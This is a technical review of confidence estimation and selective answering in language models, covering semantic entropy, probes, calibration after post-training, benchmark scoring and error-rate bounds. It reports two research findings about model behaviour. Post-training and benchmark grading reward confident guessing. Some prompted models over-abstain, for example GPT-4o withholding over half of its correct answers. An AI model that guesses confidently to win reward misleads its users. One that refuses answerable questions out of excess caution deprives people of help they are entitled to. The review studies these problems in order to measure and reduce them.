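### Errors that every sample repeats

Any score based on agreement fails when the model makes the same mistake every time. Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. For example, when they asked a model for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, it sometimes named the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D. They say the method doesn't help when a model has learned a common misconception from its training data or makes systematic reasoning errors.

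Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much this matters. They call a model's wrong main answer a self-consistent error if 15 sampled answers all mean the same as it. They tested how well several scores separate correct answers from self-consistent errors, and from all other errors. The table gives the range of AUROC across two question sets and four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

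| Confidence score | Self-consistent errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Token probabilities | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| The model's own probability that its answer is true | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal state | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
| The same, plus a second model's internal state | 0.81–0.93 | 0.89–0.98 |

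The result for semantic entropy follows almost directly from how Tan and colleagues selected the errors. When all samples agree on a wrong answer, the entropy is zero, its lowest possible value, so a correct answer can tie with that error but never look more certain. The other rows are more informative because their scores don't depend on agreement, yet they still did worse on self-consistent errors.

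Normalising the probabilities also hides some information. The formula in *Semantic Energy* (2025) divides each sampled answer's probability by the total for all the samples, so ten samples that agree have zero entropy even if the model gave each a low probability.

Self-consistent errors, in which a model gives the same wrong answer each time it is sampled, may make up a growing share of all errors as models improve. Tan and colleagues compared nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. For example, if a small model makes 300 inconsistent and 60 self-consistent errors on 1,000 questions, and a larger model cuts only the inconsistent errors, to 100, the total falls by more than half, but the share that comparing answers can't detect rises from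 17% to 38%.

A second model helps because different models tend to repeat different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues therefore give the first model's answer to a second model and train a classifier on the second model's internal state. Even second models with 3 billion parameters improved error detection, though larger ones helped more.

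### Confidence in long answers

An essay or a biography can be partly right, so a single probability that it is correct isn't very useful. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-known people and split them into 150 factual claims, of which 45 were wrong. A typical biography had about seven claims. If each claim independently had a 70% chance of being right, only 8% of the biographies would be free of errors. A system that required every claim to be right would withhold nearly all the biographies, even though 70% of their claims were true.

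Scoring each claim separately is more practical. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) treats an answer as a set of claims $c_1, \dots, c_N$, each with a confidence $p_i$ between 0 and 1 and a label $z_i$ that is 1 if the claim is correct. Coverage is the share of claims the system keeps, and selective risk is the error rate among them. Because deleting claims can leave the question unanswered, the paper also aims for answers that fully cover the question.

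Scoring whole sentences is simpler than scoring individual claims, but one sentence can mix true and false claims. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) compared the two approaches and found considerably lower AUROC for sentences. Removing low-confidence claims and rewriting the text from the remaining ones consistently improved accuracy. A later section covers methods that remove claims with a guaranteed error rate.

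To score a claim by agreement, a system can sample several complete answers and count how many contain the claim. *DECK* (2026) defines consistency for claims in this way, but leaves open how to match claims across answers that word and order them differently. A claim can also be missing from an answer without being doubtful, since one sampled biography may discuss a person's family while another discusses their career.

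Farquhar and colleagues get around this by having GPT-4 write, for each claim, six questions that the claim would answer. The original model then answers each question three times. The system computes the semantic entropy of the three new answers together with the original claim, and averages it over the six questions. On the 150 claims, this average separated true claims from false ones better than asking the model whether each claim was true. Most of the method's errors came from questions that didn't address the main point of the claim.

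Text is also hard to divide into single claims. *IUQ* (2026) gives the example "Nobuhiro was born in 1976, in Osaka, Japan", which a model returned as one claim although it contains two. Suppose three new answers about the birthplace all say Osaka, while three about the year say 1976, 1974 and 1981. Counting the original claim, the entropy is 0 for the place and 1.04 for the year. The average of 0.52 understates the uncertainty about the year. *IUQ* asks several questions per claim partly to catch such details.

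Longer texts require more computation. With six questions per claim and three answers per question, a biography of seven claims requires 126 short answers, as well as the questions. Methods that compare the claims of several complete texts also require a lot of computation. According to the 2026 comparison of claims and sentences, they need roughly $3m + 1$ additional model outputs for $m$ sampled texts, or 16 for five texts. If the original text has 20 claims, they also need about 300 comparisons between claims and texts.

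Errors in a long text also depend on one another. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, checked claims against the web and found that an unsupported claim was more likely immediately after another unsupported claim than after a supported one. The ratio of the two probabilities rose from 1.08 to 1.71 as the Qwen3 models grew from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. These follow-on errors were nearly four times as common as first errors, and their semantic entropy was 28–34% lower, presumably because an earlier false premise made the next claims more predictable. This comparison covers only unsupported claims, so it doesn't show how well semantic entropy separates follow-on errors from true claims.

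In Farquhar and colleagues' biography experiment, the prompt for each new answer included the text written so far, so earlier mistakes could influence the answer. One possible remedy, and the aim of *IUQ*, is to question the model about each claim without showing it the rest of the text.

### How the judge affects the results

To test a confidence score, researchers have to know which answers are correct. Ilia and Aziz surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text and found that 61 judged correctness automatically, usually with a language model or a measure of word overlap. Only 14 of these 61 compared the automatic judgments with human ones.

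The choice of judge can reverse the conclusions. The table below shows results for two of the seven scores that Ilia and Aziz tested, for Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA. They grouped the automatic judges by how well their verdicts matched a person's, and each group's figures are averages.

| Judge | Agreement among samples: AUROC | Rank | Entropy over strings: AUROC | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.82 | 1 | 0.67 | 7 |
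| Good automatic judges | 0.74 | 1.5 | 0.62 | 6.0 |
| Medium automatic judges | 0.64 | 6.0 | 0.75 | 3.3 |
| Poor automatic judges | 0.71 | 6.3 | 0.96 | 1.3 |

A researcher who used one of the poor judges would probably have picked the worst confidence score and rejected the best. A likely cause is that entropy over strings and judges based on word overlap have the same length bias.

Even when the judge's mistakes are random, they lower the AUROC of good confidence scores the most. Suppose three correct answers have scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and three wrong ones have 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which gives an AUROC of 1. If the judge marks the answer at 0.9 as wrong, only six of the eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer are in the right order, and the AUROC falls to 0.75. The AUROC of a useless score changes little because it is already about 0.5. Santilli and colleagues proved that errors unrelated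 to the confidence score pull its AUROC towards 0.5 without favouring any method. They also warn that using the same language model as the judge and as part of the confidence score could inflate the results, since its errors would then affect both.

A judge that usually agrees with people may still rank the confidence scores wrongly. Ilia and Aziz found that judges of similar accuracy, including good ones, produced quite different rankings. The ranking depends on whether a judge's mistakes fall mostly on answers with high or low confidence, which varies from score to score. They recommend having people label a small sample and checking whether the judge ranks the confidence scores in the same order as the human labels do. Another option, which they attribute to *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, is to combine the verdicts of several judges.

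A confidence score with a high AUROC can also have weaknesses that AUROC doesn't detect. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) tests whether a score stays the same when only the wording of the prompt or answer changes, and whether it changes when the answer's meaning does. Scores with good calibration or ranking quality often failed these tests. A system that applies a threshold to such a score might accept "It's Paris" and reject "Paris".

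### Tasks without an agreed correct answer

Nearly all of these experiments use factual questions with short answers, because people mostly agree on which answers are right. Agreement drops once a question has several readings. Ilia and Aziz had two people judge the same answers. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.88 for ordinary trivia and 0.75 for deliberately ambiguous questions. Santilli and colleagues left out translation and summarisation because even people find it hard to judge objectively whether a translation or summary is correct.

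A story as a whole can't be correct or incorrect. Ten samples of a bedtime story should differ in meaning, so high semantic entropy would reflect variety, not error. Advice is a mixed case. If half the samples recommend renting a home and half buying, the model may be guessing, or both options may suit what little the user has told it, in which case asking about the user's plans would help more than abstaining or deferring.

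An operator can still use a threshold for the parts of such an answer that someone can check, such as the interest rate in the housing advice or whether the story stays within the requested length. For the rest, the operator has to replace correctness with another standard, such as ratings from users or experts. Selective risk is then the share of answers rated below a chosen cut-off, so it depends on the raters and the cut-off.

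## What a model reports about its own confidence, and how training changes it

Sampling several answers to measure confidence in one of them takes a lot of compute, and it misses any mistake that the model repeats in every sample. Using the model's own assessment of its answer takes less compute. A system can ask the model whether the answer is true, ask it for the percentage chance that the answer is true, or train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict mistakes from the model's internal activations. How well these methods work depends on the model's training, which can reward confident answers even when they are guesses.

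### Asking whether the answer is true

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath et al. established a method for measuring a model's confidence in its own answer. They showed the model the question and its proposed answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and measured the probability that the next token was "True". With a suitable prompt, this probability was better calibrated in larger models.

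Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, adds up the probabilities of the common spellings of "True" and of "False", and computes

$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{p_{\text{true}}}{p_{\text{true}} + p_{\text{false}}}$$

If the spellings of "True" have a total probability of 0.6 and those of "False" have 0.2, the score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. The remaining 0.2 belongs to unrelated tokens and isn't counted. The check takes one extra pass through the model, but the model doesn't have to write anything.

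Phalod tested five open-weight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. On ARC-Challenge, the set of science questions, a score based on average token log-probability gave Qwen2.5-7B an AUROC of 0.56, and the check raised it to 0.89. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the check raised the same model's AUROC only from 0.59 to 0.67. It also lowered the AUROC of two other models on TruthfulQA, from 0.61 to 0.49 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B and from 0.56 to 0.36 for TinyLlama. TinyLlama's wrong answers therefore usually scored higher than its right ones. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the AUROC depended on the wording of the check and was 0.55 with one prompt and 0.62 with another.

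The large gain on ARC-Challenge is partly due to a weak baseline, since 0.56 is barely better than chance. The system took the option with the highest average log-probability as the model's answer instead of having the model write one, and the model might reject that option if asked directly. On TruthfulQA, the sum of the log-probabilities, which requires no extra pass, was often the better score. A model that has learned a misconception may both choose it and confirm it, although Phalod cautions that two benchmarks can't isolate the cause.

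### Asking for a percentage

A system can also ask the model to state its confidence in words or as a number. This takes only a few tokens and works even when the provider hides token probabilities. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) showed each model its earlier answer and had it choose one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Each phrase covered a range of ten percentage points.

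The AUROC of stated confidence varied widely in the experiments described earlier, from 0.60 on audits of patient records to 0.92 on trivia. In all four models that Kumaran and colleagues analysed, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well than token probabilities did. The two scores were only weakly correlated, at about 0.3 to 0.4.

### Predicting success from internal activations

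While a language model reads a prompt, it computes a long list of numbers, its activations, at every token. A linear probe turns the activations $h$ at one position into a probability:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

The developer trains the weights $w$ and constant $b$ on questions where the model is known to have succeeded or failed. Running the probe adds almost no computation, but the developer needs access to the model's activations and enough labelled answers to train on.

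In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, so a router can use such a probe without waiting for an answer. To get training labels, they had the smaller models answer each question 50 times and GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, five times. They chose the layer and token position by cross-validation.

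On maths problems, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.85 for three small Qwen models. On coding problems, they reached 0.67 to 0.91 across six models and settings, but a classifier given only the words of the problem reached 0.86 for one of them. With GPT-OSS-20B, the linear probe got worse as the model reasoned for longer. The table gives averages over three maths benchmarks, with success defined by a majority vote of five answers.

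| Reasoning effort | Problems solved | AUROC of linear probe | AUROC of small neural network | AUROC of question length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.46 |

A likely reason is that the probe reads the activations before the reasoning begins, and the more a model reasons, the more its success depends on what happens after that point. The neural network's recovery at high effort suggests that the information is still in the activations, but in a more complicated form. However, one of the three benchmarks, AIME 2025, has only 30 problems, so these averages are noisy. And when the task was to predict how often the model would succeed, the neural network did much worse than the linear probe at high effort.

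The activations also contain information about how hard people find a problem. On questions from a school mathematics competition, probes predicted the difficulty for students with a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87, but the correlation was only 0.40 to 0.64 when they predicted the model's own success rate. Still, a probe trained on the model's results predicted its failures better than the students' results did.

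Probes don't always improve on token probabilities. Kumaran and colleagues trained one on Gemma 3 27B using factual multiple-choice questions, and it reached an AUROC of 0.59, compared with 0.62 for the probability of the chosen answer.

### Training a model to judge what it can solve

A developer can train the model itself to decide whether to attempt a question, instead of adding a separate probe. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) had models choose, before writing any answer, between solving a problem and delegating it to a stronger system. Prompting alone didn't produce reliable choices.

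To make training labels, they sampled five answers to each question. They counted a maths problem as solvable if at least one answer was right, and a multiple-choice science question as solvable if at least three were. They then compared supervised training, in which the model imitates the correct decision, with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes a short explanation and a decision, and gets a reward of +1 if the decision matches the label and −1 otherwise.

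The table shows results for Qwen3-4B on maths. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two decisions, and the last column compares how well the model solved the problems before and after training.

| Training | Macro F1 | Solving ability kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 100% |
| Supervised, decision only | 0.41 | 13.3% |
| Supervised, with an explanation by the model itself | 0.65 | 95.0% |
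| Reinforcement learning | 0.80 | 100.7% |

Training on the decision alone nearly destroyed this model's ability to solve problems. It also made the labels out of date, because they described what the model could do before training. Yang and colleagues therefore retested each trained model to see which problems it could still solve, and judged its decisions against the new results.

A model can attempt the right number of problems but choose the wrong ones. One supervised version of Qwen3-4B chose to attempt 82.4% of the problems and could solve 81.8%, yet only 79.0% of its decisions about whether to attempt a problem were right. If it had attempted every problem, 81.8% of its decisions would have been right. After reinforcement learning, 87.8% were right.

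Reinforcement learning also beat a probe, with a macro F1 of 0.85 against 0.71, averaged over three training runs. Its lead was smaller over scores that require the model to answer first. In the run shown in the table, it scored 0.80, compared with 0.76 for the lowest token probability in one answer and 0.78 for agreement among five answers. Its main advantage is that it uses fewer tokens, since the decision and its explanation take about 151 and the model doesn't have to write a full solution first.

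The results were weaker on science questions, where the macro F1 of Qwen3-4B was 0.64. The definition of "solvable" in maths is also generous. A model with a 20% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 67% chance of getting at least one of five attempts right. Such a problem will usually be labelled as one the model should attempt, even though a single answer would be wrong 80% of the time.

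### Whether models act on their confidence

A model that can abstain might do so based on its confidence, or it might only react to features of the question, such as an obscure topic. Kumaran and colleagues designed a four-phase experiment to find out which. They turned 1,000 factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark into four-option multiple-choice questions and tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B.

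In the first phase, the model had to answer every question, and the researchers recorded the probability of its chosen option after temperature scaling. In the second phase, they repeated the questions and added a fifth option, to abstain. Because the researchers measured confidence in the first phase, the option to abstain could not have influenced it.

GPT-4o's confidence predicted its abstentions far better than the difficulty of the question did. The researchers measured difficulty as the share of 20 runs, with the options in different orders, in which GPT-4o answered correctly. In a regression with all the predictors, the effect of confidence was about ten times that of difficulty, of how easily a search could find relevant information, or of any one feature of the question's wording. The fitted rule is close to

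$$P(\text{abstain}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(T - C)/\tau}}$$

where $C$ is the confidence, $T = 0.77$ is the confidence at which the model is equally likely to answer and to abstain, and $\tau = 0.20$ sets how gradual the change is. By this formula, GPT-4o abstains 73% of the time at a confidence of 0.57 and still abstains 27% of the time at 0.97. So it doesn't apply a sharp threshold, and most of the variation in its choices remains unexplained.

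The third phase tested whether confidence causes abstention. The researchers took the average activations of Gemma 3 27B on 25 high-confidence questions, subtracted the average on 25 low-confidence ones, and added a multiple of the difference to the model's activations on new questions. Gemma abstained on 28.2% of the new questions without this change, 66.5% when pushed towards low confidence, and 7.0% when pushed towards high confidence. This is strong evidence that the difference in activations affects abstention. However, that difference may partly encode the tendency to abstain as well as confidence, because the researchers sorted the questions by how far the probability of the best answer exceeded the probability of abstaining.

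In the fourth phase, the prompt told the model to abstain if its confidence was below a stated percentage. GPT-4o abstained more as the percentage rose, but it was much too cautious. With a stated threshold of about 46%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer when its confidence was 80%. The fitted relation implies that with a stated threshold of 90%, it would withhold more than half of the answers it was completely sure of. Gemma abstained too rarely with the same prompt, on fewer than 5% of questions at every stated threshold below 80%, so the researchers had to reword the prompt. An operator who needs a particular threshold should therefore apply it to the score outside the model instead of describing it in the prompt.

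Stated confidence also helped predict abstention in all four models, even after the researchers accounted for token probabilities. This is surprising because stated confidence predicted correctness less well than token probabilities did. Models apparently base the decision to abstain partly on the less accurate signal.

### How post-training damages calibration

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then use post-training to make it follow instructions and solve problems. OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report gave the best-known evidence that post-training can damage calibration. On multiple-choice questions, the probabilities the model gave the options matched how often they were correct before reinforcement learning, but matched less well afterwards. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints the report's charts of this result.

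The two kinds of training reward different probabilities. Suppose that for a certain type of question, answer A is right 70% of the time and answer B is right 30% of the time. Text prediction penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer, so its average loss is lowest when it gives A the accurate probability of 0.7. That loss is 0.61, and it rises to 0.76 if the model exaggerates the probability to 0.9.

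Reinforcement learning for correctness gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If answer A is right 70% of the time and answer B is right the other 30%, a model that picks them in those proportions averages a reward of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, while one that always picks A averages 0.70. Training therefore pushes the model's probability of picking A towards 1, although A is still wrong 30% of the time.

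Newer models show similar overconfidence. Kumaran and colleagues needed a temperature of 4.1 to calibrate GPT-4o. That temperature lowers a probability of 0.99 to 0.75 when there are only two possible answers. In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with a reward for correctness alone. On HotPotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the trained model's stated confidence averaged 1.00 when it was right and 0.98 when it was wrong.

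Calibration error doesn't always rise, though. When Luo and colleagues trained the model on maths instead, the calibration error of its stated confidence fell from 0.40 to 0.25 on maths problems but rose from 0.44 to 0.49 on other tasks. The fall is probably due to higher accuracy, because a model that always states a confidence near 100% has a calibration error close to its error rate.

### Why grading rewards guessing

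Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing because developers select them with tests that give no credit for "I don't know". If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a model with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average by answering and zero by abstaining. Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth gave partial credit.

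They propose subtracting a penalty $L$ for each wrong answer. Answering then earns $p - (1-p)L$ on average, which is more than zero exactly when

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of $t$, the test should set the right-hand side equal to $t$, which gives

$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1, a threshold of 75% a penalty of 3, and a threshold of 90% a penalty of 9. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty for 75% as 2, but the formula gives 3.) This is Chow's rule with the penalties in different units. Kalai and colleagues also propose stating the penalty in the question, so that a model can guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high.

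They also explain where the wrong answers come from. Some facts, such as the birthdays of little-known people, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones missing from its training data. In a simplified setting, they prove that a well-calibrated model that has only learned to predict text makes errors on at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of the birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong, because when many facts appear only once, many others never appear at all. In its summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI stresses that such errors are not inevitable, because a model can abstain.

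*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of the paper published in *Nature*, tests how scoring affects a simple method for reducing errors. The model answers each question twice and abstains if the answers disagree. The table gives average scores on the 4,326 SimpleQA questions. For the last two columns, the prompt told the model how the test scored errors and abstentions.

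| Model | Accuracy without the check | Accuracy with it | Score at penalty 1 without the check | Score with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

A developer would reject the check for all four models if they looked only at accuracy, but would adopt it if they used the penalty. With ordinary prompts, the check reduced GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% of questions to 14%, while its right answers fell only from 49% to 42%.

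With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, even though the prompt stated the scoring rule. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right. So telling a model the scoring rule isn't enough if it overestimates its chance of being right.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that stating a confidence threshold in a test, as they propose, makes the test less like real use, because users rarely state one. They also acknowledge that scoring every response as right, wrong or "I don't know" ignores hedged answers such as "I would guess 1998" and treats a slightly wrong date the same as a dangerous medical error.

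The experiment also doesn't settle whether benchmark scoring causes models to guess. It shows which scoring favours an existing method, but nobody trained a model under the new scoring to see whether it would guess less. The argument about incentives is mathematically sound, but it is unknown how much of today's guessing comes from benchmarks and how much from other parts of training.

### Reasoning training and unanswerable questions

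Some questions have no correct answer for any model to give. If someone asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't state the dog's weight, the model should ask for it. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some lack necessary details, and others rest on a false premise, depend on opinion, concern events after the model's training, or have no known answer. For maths and science, the researchers deleted the information needed to solve ordinary problems.

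AbstentionBench tested 20 models and measured recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. Asking for clarification or pointing out the problem also counted as abstaining. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, judged the responses and agreed with human labels 88% of the time. Making a model larger had almost no effect on recall, even from 8 to 405 billion parameters.

Comparing reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from helps isolate the effect of reasoning training. DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B abstained 24% less on average than their ordinary counterparts. They did worse even on maths and science, the subjects of their reasoning training, and often invented information that the problems left out. Letting s1.1 reason for longer raised its accuracy on answerable problems, but its abstention recall stayed the same or fell. Results for OpenAI's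 o1 were mixed.

The reasoning traces often expressed uncertainty that the final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but fail to abstain. These findings suggest that part of the problem is in how models turn this internal information into a response, and that better prompts or training could help. In AbstentionBench, a system prompt that listed when to abstain raised recall for both ordinary and reasoning models.

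Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers released a copy after each stage of post-training. Training on good answers and on human preferences mostly increased abstention, except when the question lacked necessary details. The last stage, reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, reduced abstention. This fits the argument about incentives, because that stage rewards right answers but not recognising that a question has no answer.

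The reasoning models in these comparisons date from early 2025. Newer models score much higher on AA-Omniscience, the benchmark that penalises wrong answers, but a model can also raise its score by knowing more. The benchmark's questions are also answerable, so the scores don't show whether reasoning training still makes models answer unanswerable questions.

### Training that rewards useful confidence

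If rewarding correctness alone makes stated confidence useless, a developer can add a penalty for miscalibration, as Damani et al. (2026) do. For a stated confidence $s$ between 0 and 1, a right answer receives a reward of $1 - (1-s)^2$ and a wrong one receives $-s^2$. The average reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the model's probability of being right. For example, a model that is right 70% of the time averages 0.49 if it always states 0.7, but 0.40 if it always states 1.

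Luo and colleagues reward the ranking instead, because selective prediction depends on right answers scoring above wrong ones. Their method sorts a batch of $N$ answers from least to most confident. The answer in position $r$ has the weight

$$\alpha_r = \sum_{j=1}^{r} \frac{1}{N-j+1}$$

and earns $+\alpha_r$ if it is right and $-\alpha_r$ if it is wrong. With four answers, the weights are 0.25, 0.58, 1.08 and 2.08. A wrong answer therefore costs 2.08 if it is the most confident of the four, and only 0.25 if it is the least confident. These weights come from the AURC, in which a confident mistake counts at almost every level of coverage.

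They trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotPotQA with each reward and tested it on questions of the same kind:

| Reward | AURC | ECE | Accuracy at 10% coverage | Mean confidence when right | Mean confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.56 | 0.56 | 45.5% | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Correctness and calibration | 0.51 | 0.05 | 53.5% | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Ranking | 0.44 | 0.24 | 66.0% | 0.89 | 0.52 |

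The calibration reward produced a very low calibration error, but the model stated nearly the same confidence for right and wrong answers. The ranking reward left a larger calibration error but separated right answers from wrong ones much better. It also gave the best AURC on six datasets not used in training, though this was only slightly better than the untrained model's (0.41 against 0.44).

A test on medical exam questions shows how far this is from practical use. The models trained on HotPotQA answered 57% to 59% of these questions correctly. The researchers chose confidence thresholds on one half of the questions, aiming for 75% accuracy on the other half. The model trained with the correctness reward could not reach 75% at any threshold. The model trained with the ranking reward reached 78.9%, but answered only 3.0% of the questions, or about 38 of 1,273. The model trained with the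 calibration reward answered about 18 and got 72.2% of them right. With so few answers, the difference in accuracy between the last two models could easily be due to chance.

The method also needs answers that a program can check, so it doesn't yet apply to essays or long conversations. Luo and colleagues point out that optimising the whole risk-coverage curve doesn't guarantee good coverage at any particular error rate, and suggest training for a known target instead.

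### Abstaining too much

A model can also withhold answers that it would have got right. In the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, every question had a correct answer among the options, but the prompt for the second phase said that some questions might not have one and that it was "better to be safe than sorry". GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Wrong answers fell from 36.3% of all questions to 13.4%, and right answers from 63.7% to 30.0%.

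Abstaining removed about 53% of the model's right answers and about 63% of its wrong ones. Accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%, and abstaining at random would have left accuracy unchanged.

A threshold on the model's confidence could probably have done much better than the model's own decisions to abstain, which left much of the information in its token probabilities unused. Kumaran and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.90 for GPT-4o's calibrated token probabilities. If those probabilities ranked these questions that well, answering the 43.4% with the highest probabilities would have given an accuracy of at least 81%, whatever their distribution.

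Models also differ greatly in how often they abstain. The four models in the main analysis abstained on 27% to 82% of the questions, and a fifth, Llama 3.1 70B, abstained on only 4%. The researchers suggest that training affects how much weight models give to avoiding errors and avoiding unnecessary abstentions, but they didn't test this.

Over-abstention was less of a problem in AbstentionBench, which mixes answerable and unanswerable questions. Kirichenko and colleagues found that precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate, was generally high, and that the system prompt encouraging abstention didn't reduce it much. But precision can stay high even if a model refuses many answerable questions, as long as unanswerable ones are common in the test. If a model abstains on 90 of 100 unanswerable questions and 10 of 100 answerable ones, its precision is 90%. If the test has 1,000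 answerable questions instead and the model abstains at the same rates, its precision drops to 47%. In most applications answerable questions are far more common than unanswerable ones, so an operator needs to measure how many of them the model refuses.

Penalties for wrong answers can hide the same problem. A model that always abstains scores zero under the rule Kalai and colleagues proposed. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four frontier models score below zero without the consistency check. Ranking by score alone would put the model that always abstains first, so the score needs to be reported with coverage.

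## Setting a threshold that keeps errors below a target

An operator who wants at most 2% of a system's answers to be wrong usually runs the system on questions with known answers, measures the error rate among answers scoring above each possible threshold, and keeps the lowest threshold that meets the target. Setting the threshold at 0.98 instead is unreliable because few confidence scores are calibrated well enough. Testing thresholds on known answers works with any score, since only the order of the answers matters. But a threshold that meets the target on a few hundred examples may do worse on new inputs, so the operator has to allow for chance.

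### Upper bounds on the error rate

Suppose the system answers 500 of the labelled questions at some threshold and gets 10 wrong. The observed error rate is 2%, but the true rate could be higher if the sample was lucky. For $n$ answers with $k$ errors, the upper confidence bound $b$ solves

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j}\, b^j (1-b)^{n-j} = \delta$$

The left side is the chance of seeing $k$ errors or fewer if the true error rate is $b$. The operator chooses $\delta$, the accepted chance that the bound is too low. Setting $\delta = 0.05$ gives a 95% bound. For 10 errors in 500 answers, the bound is about 3.4%, so the operator can certify a target of 4% from this sample but not one of 3%.

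With no errors, the equation becomes $(1-b)^n = \delta$. Certifying a 1% error rate then takes 299 answers, all of them correct. With one wrong answer it takes 473, and with five it takes 1,049. Only answered questions count, so a system with 40% coverage needs about 750 labelled questions to produce 299 answers.

A simpler formula, the Hoeffding bound, adds $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$ to the observed error rate. It is much looser when errors are rare. For 10 errors in 500 answers, it gives an upper bound of 7.5%, and certifying an error rate of at most 1% would take almost 15,000 answers without an error.

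### Correcting for the search

A 95% bound has a 5% chance of being too low at one threshold chosen in advance. Trying many thresholds and keeping the one that looks best raises the risk, because each bound tested could be too low. With ten independent tests, the probability that at least one bound is too low would be about 40%. Tests of neighbouring thresholds share most of their answers, so the real figure is lower, but it can still be well above 5%.

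The simplest correction divides $\delta$ by the number of thresholds. The table shows the effect when the overall chance of failure is 5%.

| Thresholds tested | $\delta$ for each test | Bound for 10 errors in 500 | Error-free answers needed to certify 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 3.4% | 299 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 4.2% | 528 |
| 100 | 0.0005 | 5.0% | 757 |

Geifman and El-Yaniv use a binary search in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* to keep the number of tests small. They sort the $m$ labelled examples by confidence and test the middle example's score as a threshold. If the error bound at that threshold is below the target, they try a lower threshold to answer more inputs. Otherwise, they try a higher one. The search takes about $\log_2 m$ steps, or 10 for 1,000 examples, and each step uses $\delta$ divided by the number of steps.

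Their method certified an error rate of at most 1% on CIFAR-10, with a 0.1% chance that the guarantee would fail. It answered 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. On CIFAR-100, which is harder, it answered only 21.3% of the images with a 2% target. With the same target on ImageNet, it answered 25.9% when the network's first choice had to be right, and 59.4% when the right label only had to be among its top five.

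The search relies on the error rate falling as the threshold rises. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, point out that this isn't always true, so the search may end at a threshold that misses the target. The method reports the final bound, so the operator can notice when this happens. The proof also requires each tested threshold to be fixed in advance, but the search picks it using errors it has already counted, so dividing by the number of steps may be too lenient.

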